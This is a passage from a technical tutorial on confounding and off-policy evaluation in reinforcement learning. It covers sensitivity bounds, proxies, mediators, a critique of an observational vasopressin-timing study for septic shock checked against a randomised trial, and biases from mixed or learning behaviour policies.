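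Survival with the drug is lowest if the patients who survived all get the smallest weight, which gives 0.66 × 0.625 = 0.41. It is highest if the patients who died do, which gives 1 − 0.34 × 0.625 = 0.79. (In both cases, the other patients' weights rise to keep the average at 1, and they stay within the limit.) The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.45 to 0.825. The effect is therefore between −0.41 and +0.34. Other values of Γ give these ranges:

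| Γ | Range of the drug's effect on survival |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 exactly |
| 1.21 | −0.12 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.30 to +0.17 |
| 4 | −0.41 to +0.34 |
| No limit | −0.53 to +0.47 |

The second row is the most useful to the analyst. A hidden variable that raised some patients' chance of treatment from 50% to 55%, and lowered others' correspondingly, could account for all of the drug's apparent harm. The raw difference is therefore weak evidence of harm, though the drug may still be harmful.

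The data can't determine Γ. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) suggest judging it against the recorded variables. In a study of lung cancer prevention, for example, a hidden variable is unlikely to matter more than smoking. This comparison is reassuring only if the record includes the main influences. In the hospital example, an analyst who compared the missing variable with patients' hair colour would choose a Γ close to 1 and get a narrow range that excludes the truth.

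### Bounds over many steps

A *confounded Markov decision process* is a Markov environment whose full state has a recorded part, S, and a hidden part, U. The behaviour policy may use both, and the target policy uses only S. To bound the target policy's value, Kausik and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step they calculate

V̲ₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) min E[w(Rₜ + V̲ₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁)) | s, a],

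where π is the target policy, V̲ is the lower bound on its value, and the minimum is over all weights that Γ allows. This is the Bellman equation with the ordinary average replaced by the worst permitted one. Taking the maximum gives an upper bound.

Suppose severity is drawn independently each day according to the hospital's figures, and the survival figures are the chances of a crisis-free day. If every patient is treated for ten days, the raw estimate is 6.6 crisis-free days, the truth is 7.5, and the bounds for Γ = 4 are 4.1 and 7.9. The gap between the bounds grows in proportion to the number of days. It can grow faster when actions affect later states, because an error in the chance of reaching a bad state changes the value of all the remaining steps. Kausik and colleagues prove that, for Γ slightly above 1, the worst error grows at most with the square of the number of steps.

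Bruns-Smith and Zhou make the calculation practical for states and rewards with many possible values. The worst permitted average is a weighted sum of the ordinary average and the average of the worst outcomes. With Γ = 4 and a treatment probability of ½, the weights are 0.625 on the ordinary average and 0.375 on the average of the worst fifth of outcomes. An analyst can estimate both averages by regression at each step, and can choose the policy with the best worst case. Bruns-Smith and Zhou illustrate the method on records of sepsis patients in intensive care.

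These methods assume that the hidden variable is *memoryless*, which means it doesn't depend on earlier states, actions or hidden values once the current recorded state is given. An accident during treatment could be memoryless, but a genetic condition is not.

A persistent hidden variable can bias an estimate far more. Suppose half of a ward's patients are resilient, the resilient patients all survive, the others all die, and the treatment has no effect. Each day, doctors treat resilient patients with probability 0.55 and the others with probability 0.45. Of the patients treated on one particular day, 55% survive. For patients treated ten days in a row, the odds of being resilient are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of them survive, compared with 12% of those never treated over the same ten days. If doctors treated every patient every day, or never treated anyone, 50% would survive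 in either case. Namkoong and colleagues show that, in general, a small amount of confounding in every decision can cause a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore recommend the narrower assumption, where plausible, that only one decision was confounded. Their example is the choice to give antibiotics when a patient arrives at hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition might delay the diagnosis of sepsis and worsen the outcome, while later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In the example of the resilient patients, if only the first decision depended on resilience, survival among patients treated for all ten days would be 55%, an error of 5 points instead of 38. In Namkoong and colleagues' simulations of sepsis care and of interventions for autistic children, the bounds under this assumption were narrow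 enough to compare policies.

If the hidden variable never changes during a run, it may be possible to infer it from long runs. Kausik and colleagues group runs whose states evolve in similar ways and evaluate the target policy within each group. In a sepsis simulator, this method did significantly better than a standard method that ignored confounding. The method works only if the recorded states evolve differently enough between the hidden groups to tell them apart.

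An analyst can partly test whether the confounders are memoryless. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under some technical conditions, if the recorded states and actions are Markov, then any hidden variable affecting the actions must be memoryless. The analyst can therefore check whether earlier steps improve predictions made from the current step. They do for the resilient patients. Among those treated on the last day, 60% survive if they were also treated the day before, and 50% if they were not. If adding earlier steps to the state doesn't remove such patterns, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method and recommend measuring more variables or modelling the hidden state explicitly.

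Passing the test doesn't rule out confounding, because the shop manager's record would pass too. The test helps an analyst decide how to calculate the bounds, but Γ still has to come from outside the data.

### Proxies for the hidden variable

Some records contain an imperfect measure of the missing variable. Suppose the hospital's severity column is gone, but the record still has notes in which nurses labeled 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients "severe". Adjusting for the label as if it were severity gives an effect of +0.05. The sign is now right, but the estimate is still too low by 0.10, because patients with the same label differ in severity and doctors responded to the difference.

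If the note's error rates are known, the analyst can correct for them. Of the 500 treated patients, 370 have a "severe" note. If x of the 500 are really severe, then 0.9x + 0.1(500 − x) = 370, so x = 400. The same calculation for the 330 treated survivors, 225 of whom have a "severe" note, gives 240 severe survivors. The survival rate among treated severe patients is therefore 240/400 = 0.6, as in the original table.

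Usually nobody knows the error rates, and *proximal causal inference* uses a second proxy in their place. Suppose 75% of severe patients and 25% of mild ones came by ambulance:

| Group | Share with a "severe" note | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, came by ambulance | 0.838 | 0.623 |
| Treated, came another way | 0.557 | 0.729 |
| Untreated, came by ambulance | 0.443 | 0.629 |
| Untreated, came another way | 0.162 | 0.769 |

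Within each treatment group, both columns depend only on the share of patients who are severe, so survival changes linearly with the share of "severe" notes. Among treated patients, survival falls by 0.375 as that share rises from 0 to 1. Half of all patients have a "severe" note, and at a share of 0.5 the lines give survival rates of 0.75 for treated patients and 0.60 for untreated patients. The difference is +0.15, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing any patient's severity or the note's error rates.

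This calculation requires that, given the patient's severity, the way the patient arrived affects neither survival nor the nurse's note. The drug must not affect the note either, which is a reason to use notes written before treatment. Both proxies must also vary enough with the hidden variable, a condition called *completeness*. If equal shares of severe and mild patients arrived by ambulance, the two points on each line would coincide and no line would be determined. If the shares were nearly equal, small sampling errors would change the line greatly. A hidden variable with more than two values needs proxies with more values too.

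Earlier and later observations in a trajectory can sometimes serve as the two proxies. Bruns-Smith and Zhou caution that completeness can't be verified from the data and that estimating effects this way is statistically difficult.

### Mediators

The effect can be identified from a recorded *mediator*, a variable through which the action affects the outcome, without any information about the confounder. Suppose a different drug works only by restoring blood pressure. Pressure is restored in 80% of patients who take the drug and 30% of those who don't, regardless of severity. Restored pressure raises every patient's chance of survival by 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.9 for mild patients and from 0.3 to 0.5 for severe ones. Half of the patients are severe, and doctors again treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones.

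The raw survival rates are 0.54 with the drug and 0.68 without it, a difference of −0.14. An analyst who doesn't know severity can split the problem in two:

- The drug raises the chance of restored pressure by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Nothing confounds this comparison.
- Restored pressure raises survival by 0.58 − 0.38 = 0.2 among treated patients, and by 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.2 among untreated ones. Comparing patients with the same treatment removes the confounding, because severity is related to blood pressure only through treatment.

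The effect of the drug is 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10. This is an example of the *front-door formula*,

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ P(a′) E[Y | m, a′],

where m is the mediator and a′ runs over the recorded actions.

The formula fails if the drug also affects survival by a route other than blood pressure, or if blood pressure responds less to the drug in severe patients. Both are likely for real drugs. The assumptions are easier to defend when people designed the pathway. For example, if a recommendation can influence a customer only by changing what appears on a screen, the screen's contents are a complete mediator, provided the log records all of them.

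### Variables missing only when the policy is used

Sometimes the data include a confounder that the new policy won't be able to use. For example, an ambulance service might want a rule for giving the drug before anyone has assessed the patient's severity, while the hospital's database records the severity that its doctors assessed later. The drug's effect is still identified because the analysis can adjust for severity, even though the crew won't know it.

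The analyst applies the adjustment formula among patients who look the same to the crew:

E[Y | do(a), s] = Σᵤ P(u | s) E[Y | a, s, u],

where s is what the crew can see and u is severity. If the crew knows nothing relevant and the drug works the same way in the ambulance, this gives the original effect of +0.15, so the crew should give the drug to everyone. An analyst who dropped severity from the data because the crew can't use it would recommend the opposite.

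With several decisions, the variable belongs in the stepwise formula, but the target policy should not use it as an input. Severity affects what happens to the simulated patients, while the policy chooses each action only from the observations that will be available.

### Vasopressin in septic shock

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors usually treat it first with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the best timing from the records of 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals.

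They divided each patient's stay into hours and described each hour with 14 changing variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and organ support. A reinforcement learning algorithm used 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to learn in which states to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues then compared the learned rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients elsewhere:

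| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This is the effect of following the rule only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival. The record lacks the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues also mention that patients who received vasopressin early might have been monitored more closely. If the closer monitoring saved them, ordering every doctor to start the drug early would not reproduce the benefit.

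The reported *E-value* is 1.46, which means a hidden variable would need a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both the action and the outcome to account for the whole association. For a risk ratio R above 1, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)). When the outcome is common, as death from septic shock is, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The odds ratio here is 0.81, so its square root is inverted to get a ratio above 1, giving R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11. The same calculation for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives an E-value of 1.27, so a hidden variable of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

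Kalimouttou and colleagues describe a confounder that increases both adherence to the rule and mortality, but such a confounder would make the rule look worse than it is. To create a false benefit, a hidden variable must make adherence more likely and death less likely, as attentive care might. The E-value was also designed for a single action, while OVISS has up to 120 hourly decisions per patient. A persistent difference between patients or doctors could therefore have a large total effect while changing each hour's decision only slightly.

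Kalimouttou and colleagues ran further checks, with mixed results. When they added hospital characteristics for the largest group of patients, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, it was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was also not statistically significant with two-hour steps or a different weighting of the rewards. They also tested whether death fell in an odd or even time block, an outcome the rule should not affect, and found an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). This is consistent with no association, but the interval is too wide to exclude a bias as large as the apparent benefit.

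Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to assess such studies. They add antibiotics, bacterial culture results and other blood pressure drugs to the list of missing confounders, and conclude from the E-value that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the result. They also point out that 14 current measurements may not distinguish patients with different histories who need different treatment. Their other main criticism is of the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Before discounting, 21 such reductions would outweigh a death, so the algorithm might learn to lower the dose even when that makes patients less likely to survive.

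Murray and colleagues consider the apparent benefit larger than expected from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). But if 40% of patients would otherwise die, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside the trials' interval.

More importantly, those trials tested a different intervention. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, the VASST trial randomised 778 patients to norepinephrine alone or with vasopressin and found no overall survival benefit. A trial of whether to give a drug can't determine when to start it, just as the effect of treating today doesn't determine the value of a whole policy. Other observational evidence on timing is less favourable to OVISS. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin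 in Septic Shock Patients* discusses an analysis of large public databases and concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than arbitrary time limits.

A randomised trial, VASSPR, has now tested the timing of vasopressin for septic shock. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and recommending it at 0.4, with the starting recommendation chosen at random. *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that, among 3,959 adults, survival, time in hospital and other measures of recovery did not differ significantly between the two strategies.

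The trial was large enough to make this informative. Peltan and colleagues expected 33% of patients to die under the later strategy, and planned to enrol 2,050 patients to detect a fall of 5.4 percentage points. An odds ratio of 0.81 would mean a fall of about 4.5 points, and the trial enrolled almost twice as many patients as planned. However, Peltan and colleagues also expected nearly a third of patients never to reach the lower dose threshold, and doctors were free to ignore the recommendation. Both would shrink the difference between the groups.

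VASSPR therefore makes it less likely that starting vasopressin earlier saves many lives in general. It did not test the OVISS rule, which also uses time since onset, organ failure and blood lactate, and might identify the patients who benefit from an early start. Settling this would require a trial that randomised patients or hospitals to the OVISS rule or usual care and compared deaths.

Researchers could also check the observational method at much lower cost. They could take records from before the trial at the same 13 hospitals, use the OVISS variables and adjustments to estimate the effect of starting at 0.1 instead of 0.4, and compare the estimate with VASSPR's result. A large estimated benefit would suggest that the 14 variables leave out something that influenced the doctors.

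## Whether the same policy acted throughout the record

The proof that conditioning on the state is enough applies when one fixed policy chose every action. The policy can change during a record, for example when hospital staff change shifts or a company updates its software, and the log may not show which policy was acting even if it contains everything the decision-makers saw. If several policies produced the record, the average return after an action can be a badly wrong estimate of the action's effect, even in a Markov environment whose full state is in the log.

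### Two agents and a choice that does nothing

Suppose a task has two steps, and at each step an agent chooses 0 or 1. The reward is the second choice, and the first choice has no effect on anything. Two agents each handle half of the runs from start to finish. At each step, agent H chooses 1 with probability 0.9 and agent L chooses 1 with probability 0.1. Neither takes its earlier choice into account, and the log doesn't record which agent handled each run.

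In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| First choice | Runs by H | Runs by L | Runs with reward 1 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 50 | 410 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 90 | 0.18 |

The first choice appears to raise the reward by 0.64 only because it indicates whether H or L will make the second choice. If a coin flip decided the first choice, H and L would each handle half of the runs in both rows, and the mean reward would be 0.5 in both.

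In a causal graph, the agent is a common cause of both choices, which creates the back-door path first choice ← agent → second choice → reward. Doctors who habitually prescribe two drugs together create the same kind of path. Confounding by the agent is easier to correct than confounding by the unrecorded severity of a patient's illness, because the agent's identity affects the reward only through logged actions.

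### Whole runs and single steps

The figures 0.82 and 0.18 are averages over whole runs, called Monte Carlo estimates in reinforcement learning. The stepwise formula instead chains one-step estimates, using some policy for the later steps. One option is the *pooled policy*, which takes each action in each state as often as the agents in the log did overall.

If the first choice doesn't affect the state at the second step, the pooled policy chooses 1 there half the time. The stepwise estimate is then 0.5 after either first choice, which is correct.

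Suppose the second state also records the first choice. In runs that began with a 1, the agents chose 1 again 82% of the time, so the stepwise formula with the pooled policy returns 0.82 and 0.18. Adding a variable that is irrelevant to the environment has brought the error back. The pooled policy gave the right answer before only because the second state contained no information about which agent was acting.

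These figures would be correct for an agent trained to imitate the log by choosing each action as often as the recorded agents did in the same state, a method called *behavioural cloning*. Unlike H and L, this clone would take its own first choice into account and repeat it 82% of the time. Its expected reward would therefore be 0.82 if it were forced to start with a 1 and 0.18 if it were forced to start with a 0.

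The clone and the two original agents would produce indistinguishable records, with 41% of runs going 1, 1, another 41% going 0, 0, and 9% each going 0, 1 and 1, 0. Longer runs don't resolve the ambiguity. With a third step, H and L together choose 1 in 89% of runs that began 1, 1, but in only 50% of runs that began 0, 1. A clone could reproduce this if it remembered all its choices, but not if it remembered only the latest. Telling an agent with a memory from a mixture of agents with fixed habits therefore requires knowing how the agents work.

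A clone of this kind can also go wrong by treating its own past choices as if the expert had made them. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, in which an expert knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. The best machine paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An imitator that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs shown. An imitator that learned only from the payouts was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three. Three runs are too few to measure how often the failure occurs, but its cause is clear from the mathematics.

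### Who continues after the action

The phrase "the reward after a first choice of 1" is ambiguous unless we specify the policy that makes the second choice. If that policy chooses 1 with probability q regardless of the first choice, the expected reward is q after either first choice. An analyst can calculate this from the unlabelled log because the reward for a second choice doesn't depend on who made it. The expected reward is 0.9 if H makes the second choice and 0.1 if L does. If the original agent continues in each run, the average is 0.5.

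Even a correct estimate of an action's effect can mislead someone whose later actions will differ from those in the record. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes training data that contain a few runs by an excellent policy and many by a poor one. In such data, a good action may predict a bad outcome because the poor policy usually acts next.

Suppose 5% of a game's players are experts. A risky opening always wins for them but wins only 10% of the time for everyone else, while a safe opening wins 40% of the time for anyone. If all players picked their opening by flipping a coin, the risky one would win 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of the games in which it was played. This is its true average effect when the usual mix of players continues the game, but an expert who relied on this average would wrongly choose the safe opening. If instead only experts played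 the risky opening, it would win every recorded game in which it was played, but a non-expert who copied them would win only 10% of the time.

### What pooled data can show

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, consider logs in which a hidden context h, such as the user or the agent's goal, determines the policy for each run. They use two results about these mixtures. The first, a classic one, is that a single Markov policy visits each state as often, on average, as the whole mixture does:

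β(a | s) = Σₕ p(h | s) βₕ(a | s).

Behavioural cloning learns this policy. The weights p(h | s) describe who tends to be in each state. In the state that follows a first choice of 1, H is acting with probability 0.9, so the clone chooses 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

These weights matter for predicting the average return. Suppose the task now gives a reward of 1 only if both choices are 1. H succeeds in 81% of runs and L in 1%, so their average return is 0.41. The clone chooses 1 first with probability 0.5 and again with probability 0.82, so its average return is also 0.41. Averaging H's and L's probabilities with equal weights would instead give a policy that always chooses 1 with probability 0.5, and its average return would be only 0.25. In general, averaging several policies gives a policy whose value differs from their average value. *Provably Learning Nash Policies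 in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) deals with this by averaging how often the policies visit each combination of state and action, then constructing a policy from the result.

Ghugare and colleagues also show that the clone and the mixture can have different futures after the same state, even though they visit every state equally often overall. In their example, which has five states and two policies, the data contain steps from state 2 to state 3 and from state 3 to state 4, but no run contains both. The clone can go from 2 to 4 by taking one policy's action in state 2 and the other's in state 3.

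Averaging over whole runs would put the chance of getting from 2 to 4 at zero, however many runs there were. That is correct for the original policies, but another policy could get there. A stepwise method finds the route by combining parts of different runs, which researchers call *stitching*. This works because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

Single steps can generally be pooled more safely than whole runs. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that for any more complicated policy, including an ensemble or a policy that changes as it learns, some Markov policy could have generated the same distribution of transitions. In *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) use the pooled policy to estimate the long-run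 average reward of a target policy. Their method doesn't require knowing which policy produced each step, or even how many policies there were.

Pooling fails if the analyst uses the pooled policy to weight whole runs. In the original task, a policy that always chooses 1 earns a reward of 1. One way to estimate this is to divide the share of runs that contain two 1s by the probability of those choices. With the pooled probabilities of 0.5, the estimate is 0.41/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.64, more than the largest possible reward. Weighting only the second step gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. Weighting whole runs also works if each run uses its own agent's probabilities, since 0.81/(0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01/(0.1 × 0.1) are both 1.

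Chen and colleagues also prove that their pooled estimator matches the lowest-variance way of combining the data within a standard family of methods that treat each policy separately. Splitting a log by policy can therefore waste data when the target is a fixed policy and single steps are enough to evaluate it.

### Do large neural networks remove the difference?

The contrast between whole runs and single steps is sharpest when an analyst keeps a separate average for every state. Neural networks generalise between similar states, so they might combine parts of different runs without a stepwise method. Ghugare and colleagues tested networks trained to imitate the actions that preceded a desired result, and found that they failed to combine runs this way even with abundant data. Performance improved by up to 2.5 times when they added artificial training examples that took the goal from a different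 run that passed nearby.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to whole-run methods. Its experiments used agents that moved boxes around a grid. In one test, some boxes were already in place during training, but the agent had to move all of them in testing. Whole-run methods often generalised to this harder task about as well as stepwise ones, and network size mattered more than the choice of method. In another test, agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Both kinds of method became unreliable as the number of boxes grew.

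These experiments measure whether an agent can complete new tasks, not whether it estimates the effect of an action correctly. If a network were trained to predict the reward in the two-agent task from the first choice, its predictions would approach 0.82 and 0.18 as it received more data. A larger network would only fit these misleading averages more accurately.

### Which changes in the policy matter

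The sources appear to disagree about whether a policy must stay the same over time. Ortega and colleagues say imitating an expert by sampling from predictions fails in general, but can work under assumptions such as a Markov task with no missing causes and a stationary expert. Andersen and Zhao say time-invariance does not affect identification.

Andersen and Zhao discuss whether a policy's probabilities depend on the step number. Suppose the same agent acts in every run, choosing action 1 with probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. Its policy changes between steps, but its second choice is independent of its first. The mean reward is 0.1 after either first choice, so there is no bias.

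The analyst must still compare actions taken at the same step. Suppose this agent works on a different two-step task, in which each step pays 1 whatever the agent does. The return is 2 from the first step and 1 from the second. Ignoring the step number gives a mean return of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 after action 1 and 1.1 after action 0. Comparing the actions within each step correctly shows no difference in return.

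H and L are a different case because the policy varies between runs and the difference persists across steps. Andersen and Zhao's graphical conditions exclude this case when the policy to be evaluated changes only the first action, since the agent's identity is then a hidden cause of both the first choice and the later reward. Ortega and colleagues' assumption also excludes it if "a stationary expert" means one expert with one policy, because the mixture of H and L is not a single stationary policy, even though each is stationary on its own.

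| How the policy varies | Does an action reveal who acts later? | What the analyst should condition on |
|---|---|---|
| The same schedule applies in every run | No | Step number |
| A random draw picks an agent at each step | No | Nothing further |
| A random draw picks an agent for each run | Yes | Agent |
| New software replaces the old on a known date | Yes, if the analyst pools both periods | Date or version |

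The second and third rows can involve the same two agents in the same proportions. If a coin flip chose between H and L at every step, the two would be equivalent to one policy that chooses 1 with probability 1/2. The bias arises only when the same agent stays in control.

All of this assumes that H and L get similar cases. If a hospital gives its hardest cases to its most senior doctors, the doctor's identity is also related to the patient's prospects, and even the average outcome over pooled single steps can be biased.

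### Replay buffers

Many reinforcement learning agents store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. As an agent improves, its buffer accumulates actions chosen by many versions of its policy. Schulte and Poupart count this setting as observation-equivalent, so they treat its conditional probabilities as causal.

The version of the policy is a direct cause of each action, but a buffer that stores only states, actions, rewards and next states omits it. Whether the omission matters depends on what the agent estimates.

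A change of policy version during the record does not confound the action's effect on the next reward and the next state. The version affects them only through the action, so there is no back-door path and Schulte and Poupart's conclusion holds. It also holds for action values that the agent computes from these one-step quantities with the Bellman equation, because the equation specifies the policy that will act afterwards.

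The conclusion fails for the average of the recorded returns. Suppose the buffer contains equal numbers of runs from L, an early version of an agent, and H, a later one. The average return in the buffer is 0.82 after a first choice of 1 and 0.18 after a first choice of 0, but the true action values are 0.9 for both choices if H continues and 0.1 for both if L continues.

This error can be mistaken for evidence that training is working. Suppose later versions of a chess program play the endgame better and also prefer a particular opening. Games with that opening will have better results in the buffer, even if the opening is no better than any other. Averaging whole returns attributes the effect of the improved endgame to the opening. Methods that add up several recorded rewards before using an estimated value can have a milder form of the same error, because old versions chose the actions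 in between.

### Agents that learn from their own actions

The action under study can also change a learning agent's policy. That change is part of the action's effect, so removing it from the estimate would be a mistake.

Suppose H and L now learn during a run. After the first choice, each agent moves its probability of choosing 1 a fifth of the way towards the choice it just made. H's probability becomes 0.92 after a 1 and 0.72 after a 0. L's becomes 0.28 after a 1 and 0.08 after a 0. The reward is still the second choice.

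| Comparison | Mean reward, first choice 1 | Mean reward, first choice 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.856 | 0.144 | 0.712 |
| First choice set, agents keep learning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First choice set, learning switched off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The policy version at the start of the run is a common cause of both choices, so the analyst should condition on it. Within each starting version, the difference is 0.20. The version after the first choice is a consequence of that choice, so conditioning on it as well would remove the effect that passes through learning. Here it would also leave nothing to compare, because each updated version follows only one first choice.

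In the last two rows of the table, the 0.20 is the relevant value for deciding whether to correct an agent that will keep learning, and the zero is the relevant value for evaluating a frozen copy of that agent. "The current policy continues" could describe either case, so a continuation policy for a learning agent has to include the agent's update rule or specify that the agent stops updating.

Most software agents learn between runs. If someone forces an action in the first run and the agent trains on the result, this can affect every later run, which violates the assumption of no interference between cases. A thousand runs from one training process are therefore not a thousand independent tests of how the forced action affects learning. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to repeat the training process with and without the forced action.

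An analyst can sometimes evaluate a learning algorithm from an existing log. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) study problems such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor to a website, where one choice doesn't affect who visits next. They treat a learning algorithm as a policy that uses the history as well as the current visitor's details. To simulate it, the analyst runs the algorithm on each visitor in a log of random choices. If the algorithm chooses the advertisement that was shown, it learns from the recorded result. Otherwise, the analyst skips that visitor. With two equally likely advertisements, the algorithm can use about half the log.

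The simulation works because the visitors are independent of earlier choices. In an environment where actions have lasting effects, skipping a row would also skip the state change its action caused, and the remaining rows would no longer form a possible run.

People also change their policies as they learn from experience, but records of their decisions rarely identify which policy was in use. In *Inverse Online Learning*, Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) model a decision-maker's policy as a function of the current case and an unrecorded memory of earlier ones. They apply the model to decisions about accepting livers offered for transplant, and infer how the decision-maker's beliefs about the benefit of accepting changed over time. Those beliefs may differ from the actual benefit.

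Such a model could help an analyst estimate how the probability of each action changed over time. But it relies on the assumptions that the record includes everything relevant that the decision-maker saw, and that people always favour the action they believe is best. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption can generally be verified. They also assume that experience doesn't change what an action achieves. If experienced surgeons both accept more difficult organs and operate more successfully, experience is a common cause of the decision and the outcome, so the analyst has to adjust for it even when studying a single operation.

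### Recording versions and probabilities

The simplest fix is to log which version chose each action. The analyst can then compare actions within each version, or add the version to the state. In the original two-agent task, the mean reward after either first choice is 0.9 when H is acting and 0.1 when L is. To find the effect with the original agents continuing, the analyst weights these means by each agent's share of all runs, which gives 0.5 for both choices. Weighting them by each agent's share of the runs that began with a 1 would give 0.82 again.

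Logging the probability of each action also works, even without the agents' names. Each case then counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the action it received. Of the 500 runs that began with a 1, 450 have a recorded probability of 0.9 and 405 of them earned a reward. The other 50 have a probability of 0.1, and five earned a reward. The weighted mean is

(405/0.9 + 5/0.1) / (450/0.9 + 50/0.1) = 500/1,000 = 0.5.

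Bruns-Smith and Zhou use the same reweighting to describe confounding bias. They state it for hidden variables that don't persist, but it also works here because the weights remove the relationship between the agent and the first choice. The second choice needs no weight if the original agents are to make it.

The software should record each action's probability when it takes the action. Dudík and colleagues note that perfect estimates of past policies are rare in web search and advertising because of engineering constraints. The difficulty also arises in training language models, where many systems generate runs while a separate process updates the model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, as the model generates it. If the training software recalculates the probability later, the result may differ from the one given by the software that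 runs the model.

*DORA* (2026) describes training data that mix runs from several versions of a model. It weights each run using the probabilities of the version that generated it and limits how many versions old a run can be. One version number per run may not be enough if the model changes during the run. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) deals with such runs and tracks the version for every token.

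When versions change during a run, an action can affect which version acts next by taking longer. For example, a slow search may finish after an update, so that a better model completes the task. The benefit of the better model is part of the search's effect if updates will continue on the original schedule. If one frozen version will be deployed instead, the analyst should exclude that benefit by evaluating the search with the frozen version acting throughout.

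If the log contains neither versions nor probabilities, earlier actions can help identify the agent. In a longer version of the two-agent task, suppose the reward depends only on the choice after the one under study. With no earlier choices, the false effect is 0.64. Among runs whose two earlier choices were both 1, the odds that H is acting are 81 to 1, and the false effect falls to about 0.08. After four earlier 1s, it is about 0.001. Runs with equal numbers of earlier 1s and 0s still have a false effect of 0.64, but they become rare as the history grows.

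In a Markov environment, the response to an action depends only on the current state and the action, but earlier history can still help identify which policy was acting. An analyst who discards that history may therefore lose the best available evidence about the policy. The evidence must come from before the action under study, since later choices may be consequences of that action.

### Averages from adaptively collected data

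Even with complete logs, a learning agent's data need special statistical treatment. Suppose an agent tries a new action that succeeds half the time. The agent repeats the action in the next round with probability 0.9 if the first attempt succeeds and 0.1 if it fails.

If we calculate the success rate in each such log and average over many agents, we get 0.40 instead of the correct 0.50. Agents usually stop after a first failure but usually try again after a first success, and the second attempt can lower their average. There is no hidden confounder, and pooling all attempts by all agents gives 0.50. The bias comes from averaging each log separately when the results determined the log's length.

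Weighting by the recorded probabilities removes the bias. Each agent's estimate is the average of its first result and its weighted second result, which is the second result divided by the probability of the second attempt, or zero if the agent made no second attempt. The mean of these estimates is 0.50. But in one log in 40, the action fails, gets a second attempt that had a probability of only 0.1, and succeeds, so the estimate is (0 + 1/0.1)/2 = 5. The prediction-based correction from the tool-review experiment makes such estimates less extreme, provided that the prediction uses only earlier rounds. With a prediction of 0.5, the estimate of 5 becomes 2.75.

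Confidence intervals are a separate problem. Kato (2021) explains in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator from Non-stationary Logging Policy* that the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply because earlier results influence later actions, which makes the observations dependent. Versions of the theorem for dependent data generally require the variance to stabilize. Researchers have met this requirement by assuming that the agent's policy converges, collecting data in very large batches with a fixed policy in each, or rescaling each observation by its estimated variance.

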